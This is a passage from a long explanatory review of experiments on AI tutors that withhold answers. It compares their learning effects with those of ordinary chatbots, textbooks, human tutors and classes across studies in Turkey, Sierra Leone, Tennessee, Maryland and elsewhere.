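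In the final run, every reply to a student pressing for answers stayed within the limit, and no reply to an honest student needed rewriting. Pisan had repaired the system using the same kinds of scripted messages, which weakens this evidence. Even with no failures in 24 independent trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 12%. The system also can't stop a student from pasting the problem into another chatbot, and Pisan does not claim that it improves learning.

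### When the student stays stuck

A tutor with a limit on its help still has to decide when to give more. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) studied this decision in 1,260 sessions from an introductory chemistry course at an American university. The tutor used GPT-4o, with instructions never to solve the problem, to ask one question at a time and to make its hints more specific after a wrong answer. In 6,630 messages, students made an error, sounded unsure or asked for help.

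They took 150 of these messages and compared the tutor's actual replies with those from two simpler prompts. A model told only to act as a tutor gave a direct answer half the time. A model also told to guide the student without giving the answer asked a question every time and never offered even a partial hint. The original tutor varied its approach much more, mixing questions with hints, corrections and encouragement. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.6 wrote the replies for the simpler prompts. Still, an instruction not to give answers evidently leaves out what the model should do instead.

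In the real sessions, students became less likely to recover the longer they were stuck. Their next message was completely correct 39.7% of the time after the first sign of trouble, 26.2% after the third stuck message in a row and 18.8% from the sixth onward. The most useful kind of help also changed:

| Tutor's reply | Difference in recovery at the first stuck message | Difference at the fourth |
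|---|---|---|
| Asks a question from its script | +20 points | +3 points |
| Asks a follow-up question | +15 points | +3 points |
| Addresses the student's error | +5 points | +12 points |

Each figure comes from comparing similar replies with and without that kind of help, and a reply could include more than one kind. When a scripted question had just failed, 28.1% of students recovered after another scripted question and 39.8% after the tutor addressed their error, although the second figure is based on only 88 cases.

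Suppose the student who wrote 3/7 can't say which number is divisible by both 3 and 4. Asking again probably won't help much. The tutor could point out that 3/7 is less than 2/3, so it can't be the sum of 2/3 and a positive number. The student would then know that the method is wrong but would still have to find the right one.

About 20% of sessions ended before the student started carrying out a solution. In these sessions, the tutor often kept asking which concepts the problem required, and the student kept failing to name them. A rule against giving answers can therefore leave a student with no way forward, especially if the tutor is equally strict about naming mistakes. Pisan lists no rule that raises the limit just because a student has been stuck for several messages.

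These findings are observational. Students still stuck after four messages may have deeper misunderstandings than those who recover after one, which could explain part of the change in what seems to help. Recovery means only that the student's next message was correct. Ahtisham and colleagues recommend randomized trials of tutors that move from questions to specific feedback and then to partly worked solutions.

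### Choosing the next exercise

A tutor can also keep students from getting badly stuck by giving them exercises at the right level. A student who can't find a common denominator may need to practice multiples before trying 2/3 + 1/4 again, while a student who adds the fractions easily needs a harder problem.

Chung and colleagues (March 2026) studied close to 800 students in Taiwan, all of whom used a tutor that withheld answers. Only one of the two groups got exercises whose difficulty adapted to the student, so the comparison measures the effect of adding adaptive difficulty, not the effect of withholding answers.

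The adaptive group did better, but the paper urges caution about converting the effect into months of schooling, because the conversion depends on how much students normally learn in a year. A gain of 0.1 SD equals about 2.4 months of progress if a typical year raises scores by 0.5 SD, but six months if a typical year raises them by only 0.2 SD.

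## Do students learn more from a tutor that holds back answers than from an ordinary chatbot?

Students sometimes learn more from a tutor that holds back answers, depending largely on what the ordinary chatbot would have done for them. In two large experiments where a chatbot could solve the practice problems for students, they learned more from a tutor that withheld the answers. Where students had to read or attempt a question before getting help, some did better with hints and others with answers.

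To isolate the effect of holding back answers, researchers have to give some students a tutor that does so and others an ordinary chatbot, then test everyone without AI. Comparing the tutor group only with students who had no AI would mix the effect of holding back answers with the effect of having AI.

### When the chatbot could do the practice

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students practiced math in four 90-minute sessions over a semester. Some used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and others used GPT Tutor, which gave hints and withheld answers. A control group had only a textbook and notes.

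During practice, students using GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, which everyone took without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group.

GPT Tutor therefore removed a harm but produced no detectable gain over studying without AI, even though its users had more than doubled their practice scores.

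The researchers also gave GPT Tutor solutions, common mistakes and hints from teachers, which GPT Base did not have. This information, and not only the holding back of answers, may explain part of the difference in results between the two, especially during practice.

In *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* (January 2026), Li, Liu and Ye came closer to isolating the effect of holding back answers, because their two chatbots used the same model with different instructions. According to *The Answer Machine*, a blog review of the paper, 583 students in 12 analytics courses practiced with a search engine, ordinary ChatGPT or a guided version of it. The guided version had about 200 words of instructions to break problems down, provide background and never give the final answer.

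| Practice tool | Exam score compared with search engine |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | −4.18 points |
| Guided version | +9.23 points |

The guided version thus beat ordinary ChatGPT by 13.41 points on a paper exam taken without tools. Unlike GPT Tutor, it also beat the group without AI, and according to the review, the benefit lasted for weeks. Ordinary ChatGPT had raised practice scores by 7.14 points, so its practice results were again misleading.

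Students using the guided version spent 49% longer on each problem and submitted answers less similar to the chatbot's text. Each extra minute of practice with it was associated with 4.3 more exam points, while extra time with ordinary ChatGPT was associated with no improvement. Students chose how long to practice, so differences in motivation may explain some of this pattern. But it is consistent with the idea that students learn more by working out a solution than by reading one.

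### When students had to try first

A tutor can prevent copying by withholding the answer only until the student has attempted the problem, then showing the correct answer and explaining it. Two experiments compared this feedback with guiding the student toward the answer, and they had opposite results.

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, recruited 400 American adults who couldn't write an equation for a simple fence. They then practiced on three harder fence problems. In one, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with sides x and y, and a 10-foot gate on one side needs no fencing. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

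After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also got a general explanation, and a third got that explanation plus an AI-written account of their own mistake. The last group talked to a Socratic tutor, which teaches by asking questions.

One participant in the Socratic group wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, then how the gate would change it. When the participant removed a whole side, the tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side, and the participant reached the correct equation. The tutor would have given the answer if the participant hadn't found it after six replies.

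Socratic participants corrected 64% of their mistakes this way. On an unaided test right after practice, they scored 9 percentage points higher than the two explanation groups on harder versions of the practiced problems. This difference (0.24 SD) was barely statistically significant. They had no advantage on a different kind of fence problem or on one that combined several skills.

The Socratic sessions also took 13.3 minutes on average, compared with about 7 minutes for the explanation groups. Asher and colleagues did not test how much the explanation groups would have gained from spending the other six minutes on more practice. The result is a reason to use a Socratic tutor when students have time to spare, but it doesn't show that they learn more per minute.

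In *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (2026), students who got the answer after every attempt did better than students who got hints first. The study taught 199 American college students the multimedia principle, which says that people learn better from words and pictures together than from words alone. The students had to explain the principle and recognize when teaching materials followed it. After each attempt, one group got the correct answer and an explanation from GPT-5. The other group got encouragement and hints, and saw the answer only if they kept struggling.

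Students who got the answer immediately scored higher on the later test than students who got hints, according to a November 2026 Stanford University review of causal research on AI in education by Walker, Fesler and colleagues. The hints group reported more mental effort and resubmitted their work more often, but in this case the extra effort did not lead to more learning.

The subject matter may explain why the two experiments disagree. A student who knows what a perimeter is can work out the fence equation by answering smaller questions. Working out an unfamiliar principle from educational psychology is much harder, so a hint may only delay the information a student needs. The tutors also differed. The Socratic tutor kept adapting its questions, while the other moved from hints to an answer in fixed stages. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

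### Does it help to make students wait?

Some designs make students work without the assistant for a while, then let it answer normally. Experiments on these designs test the effect of when students get help, not of Socratic questioning.

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study an economics text. One group could use an AI tutor throughout, another could use it only after reading for 10 minutes, and a control group had only the text. Everyone then took a multiple-choice test without the text or the tutor and earned money for correct answers.

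Students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read before getting access, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The difference narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Unrestricted access raised scores by 0.34 SD relative to the control group, while delayed access raised them by a statistically insignificant 0.13 SD.

Students with unrestricted access read for nearly six minutes before asking the chatbot anything, then gradually asked more. Those who had to wait sent a burst of longer messages as soon as the tutor became available. Fischer and colleagues think that these students' questions had built up during the enforced reading and that the delay interrupted their learning.

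But delaying access to a chatbot can also help. In *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026), 105 university students in Spain completed three reading tasks with constant access to a chatbot, no access, or access controlled by a program that decided whether and when to allow it. On an unaided test marked out of 8, students with constant access averaged 4.03, those with timed access 5.11 and those with no access 5.25.

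As with GPT Tutor in Turkey, limiting the AI avoided a loss but didn't produce a gain over having no AI. Students with timed access sent about 2.5 requests on average, compared with 11.3 for those with constant access, so the benefit may have come from using AI less, regardless of when they used it. In Berlin, the students who had to wait sent about as many messages as the others.

Two American experiments that Walker and colleagues reviewed found that the timing of AI help had no significant effect on learning. In one, 97 graduate students wrote hints for debugging code and could see AI hints either on demand or only after submitting their own. In the other, 90 programming students used the same Socratic tutor, which offered help either when they seemed to struggle or only when they asked. Both samples were small, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest effect.

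### Socratic tutors in a single lesson and over several weeks

Blasco and Charisi, in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Students*, compared a Socratic chatbot with a direct one among 122 students aged 14 to 18 in Belgium and Spain. The students solved problems and wrote texts in a 60-minute session. Those with the Socratic chatbot interacted with it more but did not learn significantly more. Students in general struggled to apply what they had learned to new situations once they no longer had the AI.

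An hour may be too short to get used to a tutor that answers with questions. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) followed 66 graduate students in a robotics course through three lab sessions over six weeks. The study had two tutors, both using GPT-5 and the course materials. One, a Socratic tutor, replied with questions. The other rejected vague requests and requests for a solution, suggested better wording, and answered once the student had improved the request.

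In the first session, students with the Socratic tutor did much worse on the programming tasks, by 0.8 SD, but the difference had disappeared by the second session. The researchers also measured learning by testing students before and after each session. The two groups' gains differed only in the third session, when the Socratic group improved by 0.72 SD more.

The Socratic group's larger gain is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the group started the third session 0.52 SD behind and finished only about 0.20 SD ahead. Part of the gain may be an ordinary recovery from an unusually low first score. Both tutors also made students work for an answer, so the study doesn't show how either would compare with an ordinary chatbot.

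Later, 52 students used an unrestricted chatbot for a three-week project. Of the 29 who had previously used the Socratic tutor, 13 mainly asked questions aimed at understanding, compared with only 4 of the other 23. Project groups with more students who asked such questions also did better in an oral exam than groups with more students who mainly asked for help fixing errors. If larger studies confirm this, a tutor that withholds answers could be useful partly as training for the chatbots students will use anyway.

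### When an ordinary chatbot helps

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students could learn more with AI that had no teaching restrictions than with traditional resources alone. In the study, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont had up to 35 minutes to learn about and write an essay on blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing. Half could use any generative AI, and the other half only traditional resources.

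Access to AI raised scores on an immediate unaided test by 6.7 percentage points, or 0.27 SD, and the difference was still 5.1 points about a week later. These are intent-to-treat effects, so they include the students with access who never used their ChatGPT account, about a third of that group. Among students who used AI because they had access, the estimated immediate gain was 0.40 SD.

The AI group spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. ChatGPT was therefore doing some of the writing, while the test measured knowledge of the topic. In the Turkish experiment, by contrast, students could have the AI do the kind of work that the exam would test.

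Contractor and Reyes also classified students by how they used ChatGPT. About half of the users worked with it, mostly asking for explanations, and their gains on the knowledge test lasted. About a third had it do the work, and the improvement in their essays disappeared when they wrote without it a week later. Students chose these approaches themselves, so the results may partly reflect existing differences between the students.

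The experiment didn't include a tutor that holds back answers, so it can't show whether one would have taught these students more. It does show that an ordinary chatbot doesn't always harm learning, so holding back answers isn't always needed to prevent harm.

### Is copying the explanation?

The table sorts the main comparisons by whether students could get AI to do their practice.

| Study | Practice | Could AI do it for them? | Unaided result of holding back, compared with freer AI help |
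|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Math problems | Yes | Avoided a 17% loss |
| Li, Liu and Ye | Analytics problems | Yes | 13.41 points higher |
| Blasco and Charisi | Problems and writing | Probably | No significant difference |
| Asher and colleagues | Fence equations | No, they had to try first | 0.24 SD higher on practiced skills |
| *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* | Questions about a principle | No, they had to try first | Lower |
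| Fischer and colleagues | Reading a text | No exercise to copy | 0.21 SD lower with a delay (uncertain) |

Copying is a good explanation for the experiments in which ordinary chatbots did harm. Further evidence comes from ALEKS, an American math platform where some problems are text that students can paste into a chatbot and others depend on graphs that are harder to enter. Rismanchian and colleagues used 3.2 million interactions to compare the two kinds before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. When they were supervised, their odds of solving a text problem fell by about 25% relative to graph problems.

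Cutting the odds of success by a quarter lowers the success rate by less than a quarter. For example, a student who used to solve 80% of the text problems had odds of 4 to 1, and the cut reduces them to 3 to 1, or a success rate of 75%. The comparison is still valuable because it separates problems that are easy to copy from ones that are not, on the same platform and over the same period.

The Socratic tutor helped with fence equations even though participants had to attempt every problem before seeing any feedback, so copying doesn't explain the benefit. The tutor gave them extra practice, in smaller steps, on the problems they had got wrong. So a tutor that withholds answers can help both by preventing students from skipping practice and by giving them more of it. An ordinary chatbot could also provide extra practice if students asked it to quiz them.

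The type of task only partly explains the results. Tutors that held back answers worked best for procedures, such as solving equations, while chatbots that gave answers worked best for texts and concepts. But constant access to a chatbot lowered scores on the Spanish reading tasks. The results may depend more on whether the AI replaces the thinking that the test will require, which can happen with a text as well as with a math problem.

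Prior knowledge is a less convincing explanation. In Li, Liu and Ye's experiment, students who knew more about the course gained more from the guided chatbot, according to *The Answer Machine*, which makes sense if hints help only people who can follow them. But Asher and colleagues selected people who could not solve the initial problem, and those people also benefited from guidance.

Results for ordinary AI also conflict. In Berlin, AI access mainly benefited students with low scores on a first test, while at Middlebury the benefits tended to be larger for students with better grades. Some older evidence agrees with the Middlebury result. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) found that AI could help or harm students in university coding classes, and that unrestricted access widened the gap between students with little prior knowledge and their classmates.

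The timing of the test doesn't resolve the conflict either. An immediate test could overstate what students learn from an ordinary chatbot if they quickly forget it, but at Middlebury about three-quarters of the gain remained after a week. A week is short compared with a school year, though, and Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether gains from AI tools last long term.

Another possible explanation is that the content of the guidance matters more than the type of tool. GPT Tutor had advice from teachers, while the less successful hints about the multimedia principle came from AI. In another experiment, 241 German students in grades 7 to 9 used either standard ChatGPT or a version with added prompts about learning strategies or the usefulness of the subject. The prompts did not significantly improve the students' knowledge. But in Li, Liu and Ye's study, a short set of general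 instructions produced a large gain, which counts against this explanation.

### What the Stanford review adds

Walker and colleagues searched a repository of 1,686 papers on AI in education and found only 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Many are preprints, and a language model did part of the initial screening, so the researchers may have missed relevant work. Only 10 of the 52 studied students or educators in US K-12 schools, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026).

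The review found that AI was more likely to help students learn when they used it to understand material than when they had it produce work for them. Neither use helped consistently, and educational tools did not always beat general chatbots. Susanna Loeb, one of the reviewers, told Education Week that schools should still be careful with chatbots because it is so tempting to hand the learning over to them.

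An average across all these studies would hide the differences that matter most to a developer. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) describes an audit of 14 analyses that had pooled earlier studies and concluded that AI improved learning. Patrick O'Neill of Ivy Tech Community College, who did the audit, found that all 14 failed basic standards. One had combined a study of elementary school physical education with a study of simulations for medical students.

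Contractor and Reyes also averaged their estimates with 22 others from 13 randomized experiments. The average gain was 0.18 SD, but individual results ranged from clear losses to clear gains. The losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for students, and the gains from settings where it acted as a coach. That pattern is more useful than the average, although the experiments also differed in many other ways.

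### Can students tell which help taught them more?

Students' judgments were unreliable, but they did not always favor the tool that gave answers. In the fence experiment, the Socratic participants rated their learning 0.52 SD higher than the explanation groups did, about twice the difference between the groups' scores on the practiced skills. They also found the session less frustrating, despite its length.

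Extra help could raise students' confidence without clearly improving their results. Combined, the three groups that got more than the correct equation rated their learning 0.33 SD higher than the group that saw only the equation, but their test scores were not significantly better.

In Berlin, students with delayed access to the tutor were 0.22 SD more confident than the control group, and those with unrestricted access were 0.20 SD more confident, although only unrestricted access had clearly improved scores. The control group thought a student should read for about 17 minutes before using the tutor, but the students who did best had read for less than six.

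At Middlebury, access to AI raised students' test scores but made almost no difference to how much they said they knew. The students who had been allowed to use AI were later asked to estimate its effect on the scores, and they came close to the true figure. Developers may therefore learn more by asking students specifically about test results than by asking them to rate their knowledge in general, at least once the students have taken the tests.

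Students' ratings of the tutors were no better a guide to learning. The robotics students rated the Socratic tutor about 0.5 SD lower than the other tutor for helping them learn. More of Blasco and Charisi's students rated the Socratic chatbot unhelpful than the other one, although they had not learned detectably less from it. A company that relied on such ratings would have chosen the Socratic tutor for the fence problems and rejected it for the robotics course, where its users finished the last session slightly ahead.

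## Do these tutors beat studying without AI in real courses?

Some AI tutors beat studying without AI. In Sierra Leone, math classes with an AI tutor learned more than classes without one, and the gain in Tennessee middle schools was much smaller. At the University of Maryland, classes with an AI tutor got lower grades than classes without one. In Turkey, students learned more with a guided tutor than with an ordinary chatbot, but no more than with a textbook, so comparisons between AI designs don't show whether a tutor beats studying without AI.

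The answer also depends on what the students without the tutor were doing, because the same tutor will look better against a weaker alternative. Some trials compared the AI tutor with a web search or an ordinary lesson, some with other math software or a human tutor, and one with videos on unrelated subjects.

### Forty minutes before an exam

OpenAI tested study mode on more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Two groups used slightly different versions of study mode and swapped versions between subjects. A control group used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI-generated summaries turned off. Each study session was meant to last 40 minutes.

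In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group, equivalent to scoring 69 instead of 60 on a 100-point exam. Both versions had similar effects. In neuroscience, students with study mode also did slightly better, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI reports that technical problems affected how long some of them studied.

Both results are early, and both are intent-to-treat effects, so they include students who hardly used the tool. OpenAI's announcement gives no standard deviation or margin of error, so the 15% is hard to compare with gains in other trials.

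No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether study mode helped because it asks questions or because any chatbot explains microeconomics more efficiently than searching YouTube. The second explanation is plausible, since students at Middlebury College learned more with unrestricted AI than with traditional resources.

### Gemini in Sierra Leone's math lessons

Google and its partner Fab AI ran a longer trial in 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). They randomly assigned 48 classrooms, with 1,763 students in grades 7 and 8, either to continue with standard math lessons or to use Guided Learning, Gemini's study mode, in half of their math lessons. The Guided Learning classes were meant to use it for 12 hours over eight weeks in late 2025.

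Students used the tutor as part of a teacher-led lesson. The teacher introduced the goals, and students then worked in pairs with Gemini, starting from questions the teacher had prepared. Afterwards, the teacher led a class discussion and summed up the main points. Teachers in both groups had the same day of training, so the training alone can't explain a difference between the groups.

Students in the Guided Learning classrooms scored 0.258 SD higher on a test at the end, enough to move a median student to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488 SD, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate. The interval is wide, despite the large number of students, because the researchers randomized only 48 classrooms.

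Google equates the eight-week gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The figure is so high because Google assumes that a typical year there raises scores by only about 0.15 to 0.21 SD.

Students who started with higher math scores gained more. The effect grew by 0.195 standard deviations (SD) for each SD that a student's initial score was above average. If that relationship is linear, a student who started one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, and one who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. Google's researchers suspect that weak reading, unfamiliarity with computers and low motivation held some students back.

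Use was high, averaging about 15 hours per classroom, and 69% of students reached the requested 12 hours. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1%. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that requests for solutions fell from 25% of students' questions in the first week to 10% in the last. Students may have learned to use the tutor better, or learned that asking it for answers didn't work.

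The trial can't separate Gemini's effect from that of the new lesson format introduced with it. Students in the treated classrooms worked in pairs on tablets or computers, while the control classrooms kept their usual lessons. A third group with the same format and devices but no AI would have shown how much Gemini added. Google describes the intervention as an integrated approach and the teachers' contribution as just as essential as the technology.

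### Two years with Khanmigo

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo for much longer, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Students there who are behind in math attend daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy exercises, with Khanmigo available in a chat window. The tutor gave hints and asked questions but did not supply answers.

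The other grades continued their usual remedial work, and teachers in 14 of the 18 schools used other math software for at least some of it. The trial therefore compares the combination of Khan Academy and Khanmigo with a mix of small-group teaching and similar programs that lacked a chatbot.

Being in a chosen grade raised math scores by about 0.06 SD over a school year, averaged across the two years. The estimate was close to zero in the first year (0.020 SD) and 0.084 SD in the second, when students practiced more, but the two estimates do not differ significantly. These averages include many students who had caught up and left the remedial program. For students who stayed in it throughout the second year, the implied effect was 0.14 SD.

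The AI may have contributed little to even this modest gain. Students in the chosen grades averaged 10.8 hours of practice on Khan Academy in the second year. Oreopoulos and Low compare their results with estimates by Eames and colleagues for Khan Academy without Khanmigo, which range from 0.0047 SD per hour in an average classroom to 0.0086 SD per hour in the most efficient ones. At those rates, 10.8 hours of practice without AI would raise scores by 0.05 to 0.09 SD.

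The chat records also suggest this. Of the 563 students whose messages the researchers could analyze, 96% wrote to Khanmigo at least once. But the median student used it on about one practice day in three, and in 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake.

Most of the messages were brief. About 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's own questions, and another 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, while 12.6% were replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer. Bare answers don't necessarily show laziness, since a question like "What is 6 times 8?" only calls for a number.

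Students who mastered more skills improved more on the test. After accounting for the number of skills mastered, the researchers found no greater improvement among students who chatted more. They didn't assign students to chat more or less, so this comparison can't rule out a benefit for those who used the tutor seriously. The results fit the view that practice produced most of the gain.

In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window for Khanmigo, its AI tutor, open automatically soon after an exercise loaded. This did not detectably increase the number of messages students sent. Chalkbeat's *AI can help students learn new material, but many aren't using it* reports that founder Sal Khan has called the tutor a "non-event" for most students, and that Khan Academy has since redesigned the site to build Khanmigo into the exercises.

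*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested a more structured arrangement in the same district. The researchers varied whether students had an AI tutor and whether they had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. AI help made students more likely to get the next question right. On a delayed test a week later, the most encouraging results came from students who had both the tutor and the three-in-a-row requirement, but the gains were only marginally significant and came mostly from material the students had practiced.

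The Tennessee program cost only about $15 per student per year because the schools already staffed the sessions. Intensive human tutoring typically raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year but costs several thousand dollars per student. A school could therefore find Khan Academy worthwhile even if Khanmigo adds nothing, although it would be paying for a good exercise program more than for an AI tutor.

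The trial's results call for some caution because its test also determined which exercises each student got on Khan Academy, so practice may have matched that test unusually well. Tennessee's state exam wasn't used to choose the exercises, and the researchers plan to add its results.

### Against human tutors

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the British math platform Eedi, reports a seven-week trial on Eedi with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools. When a student in the tutoring group got the first question on a topic wrong, a tutor opened a chat, whereas students in Tennessee had to decide to ask Khanmigo for help.

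The researchers assigned 91 students to receive written hints about their mistakes and 74 to receive tutoring. They then randomly assigned each tutoring session to a human tutor or LearnLM, so the same student might get both. In the LearnLM sessions, a human tutor read every draft and could edit or replace it before the student saw it. Students knew that tutors might use AI, but the screen didn't show when they were using it.

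| Outcome after help | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the same question on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Solved any further question on that topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Solved the first question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because students who have just discussed a question can often answer it without understanding much more. On that measure, LearnLM's advantage over the human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4, so the two may have been equally good. LearnLM's 10-point advantage over written hints is much more certain.

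The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged or after editing one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. The most common reason for edits, accounting for 44.3% of them, was that LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had understood or lost patience. The trial therefore tested LearnLM with tutors correcting its pace, and an unsupervised version might frustrate more students.

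The comparison may also understate LearnLM's contribution. Some tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning students from its drafts. If they used these techniques in their own sessions, the human tutoring in the trial was better than it would have been without LearnLM.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutors without a human supervisor. Handshake AI, where the researchers worked, invited students through its platform to spend an hour preparing for the GRE, a US exam for graduate school admission. The 2,383 participants took a test and then got an AI tutor, a human tutor on a video call, or videos unrelated to the exam. They then took a second test with new questions and no help.

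Across 13 AI tutors, students gained 6.15 percentage points more than the control group, or between one and two more correct answers out of 27. They gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors, a difference small enough to pass the researchers' test for equivalence. When the sections were tested separately, the results were equivalent in math but not in verbal, where the average was higher with human tutors.

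The equivalence is less certain than one might expect from the number of students. Many students shared a tutor, and after adjusting for this, the test has only 1.59 degrees of freedom, a sign that it rests on very few independent comparisons. A few people probably did most of the human tutoring, and their students' results may not be typical of human tutoring in general.

The control group also did no studying beyond the roughly five minutes that all three groups spent reviewing mistakes. The trial shows that an hour with an AI tutor beats an hour of irrelevant videos, but students with a good GRE prep book might have gained just as much. The trial also tested general-purpose models rather than a study mode. The researchers gave the models only light instructions to see how well they taught without much guidance.

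The AI tutors' clear advantage was cost. The cheapest, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, cost about 7 cents per session, compared with an assumed $75 for an hour with a human tutor. If students learn even roughly as much from AI tutors as from human ones, AI tutoring is a bargain for those who would otherwise study alone, provided they spend the hour on it.

### Against a well-taught class

A good class, like a human tutor, is a demanding comparison for an AI tutor. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with active learning, in which students work through problems together in class with an instructor's help. They studied 194 students in a Harvard physics course in fall 2023. Each student had one lesson with the tutor at home and one in class, in consecutive weeks, so the researchers could compare the same student's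 results under both methods.

Students averaged 4.4 on the test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, according to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). The researchers correctly describe this as more than double the learning, but they are comparing gains over what students already knew. The scores themselves differed by about 22%. The same difference is proportionally larger when measured against the gains because they are smaller than the scores.

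The AI lesson was also shorter, with a median of 49 minutes compared with about 60 in class, according to Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian news report. Students said they felt more engaged and motivated with the tutor, so in this case their approval was consistent with their test results.

Kestin taught the course, and the research team wrote the tutor's instructions for each lesson. The tutor was therefore closer to a carefully planned lesson delivered by a chatbot than to a general study mode, which has to handle whatever a student asks about. Students could also work at their own pace, which they couldn't do in class, so a good interactive worksheet might have produced part of the gain. Each test covered only one lesson, so the results are weak evidence of how students would do on a final exam.

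### Lower grades at Maryland

The University of Maryland had built an AI study assistant and was considering offering it in every course. The provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked for a trial first. Liu, Sweet and colleagues report the results in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, released as a working paper in October 2026. (This is a different group from Liu, Christian and colleagues, who studied persistence on fraction problems.)

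The trial covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in fall 2025. The researchers grouped similar courses and randomly assigned half the instructors to add the assistant to their course website. The assistant used GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor selected. Instructors could set it to direct instruction or to a tutoring mode, so the trial tested access to an AI assistant in general, not just to one that withholds answers.

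Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower with the assistant. Playtech reports that this comparison covered 1,353 students and that the difference was 4.12 points on a 100-point scale. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The estimated loss for students who were the first in their family to attend college was more than twice that for other students.

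In the same-course comparison, students in the sections with the assistant were also active on the course website on fewer days (−0.51 SD) and took part much less in online activities such as discussions and quizzes (−0.90 SD). Some decline would be harmless, since a student can ask the assistant when an essay is due instead of looking it up, but students who skip quizzes miss out on practice.

Yet only 14.63% of the students with access ever tried the assistant, and about 40% of those used it for only one session. Nearly three-quarters of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while 11.3% involved practice or test preparation and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work.

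Low use makes so large an effect hard to explain. Suppose the assistant lowered the grades only of students who used it, and that use was about as common in the same-course sections as elsewhere. Then each user's grade would have had to fall by:

4.12 / 0.1463 ≈ 28 points out of 100

A student can't plausibly lose 28 points by using a chatbot once or twice. Either the assistant's presence changed what the other students or the instructors did, or something else lowered the grades.

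Rice suggested in Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) that offering the assistant may have signaled that AI was acceptable, which prompted students to use other chatbots. This is possible, but very many students would have had to switch. The biggest loss that Liu, Christian and colleagues measured in their short trials was 0.45 SD. If switching to a chatbot caused each student a loss that large, more than 80% of a class would have had to switch because of the signal to lower the average by 0.37 SD.

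Homework scores also count against this explanation. In the Chinese school records and the Turkish experiment, AI raised scores on homework or practice but lowered them on exams. At Maryland, the effect on homework was zero or negative. If most of the class had started getting answers from ChatGPT, their homework scores should have risen.

Instructors who expected the assistant to handle questions may have held fewer discussions, posted fewer quizzes or been less available. Students with and without the assistant did not differ significantly in the share of assignments they handed in or in whether they met deadlines, so the drop in participation may partly reflect how many activities the instructor set. Final grades have a similar weakness because instructors can set and mark work differently, and these instructors knew whether they had the assistant.

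Chance could account for some of the gap too. There were about 79 students per instructor. If 10% of the variation in grades lies between instructors, the formula for randomizing whole classes gives:

1 + (79 − 1) × 0.1 = 8.8

The 2,379 students then provide about as much information as 270 students randomized individually, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.34 SD or more. Comparing similar courses with each other makes somewhat smaller effects detectable, but the same-course comparison has fewer students. When a trial can reliably detect only large effects, its statistically significant estimates tend to be too large, because smaller estimates would not have reached significance.

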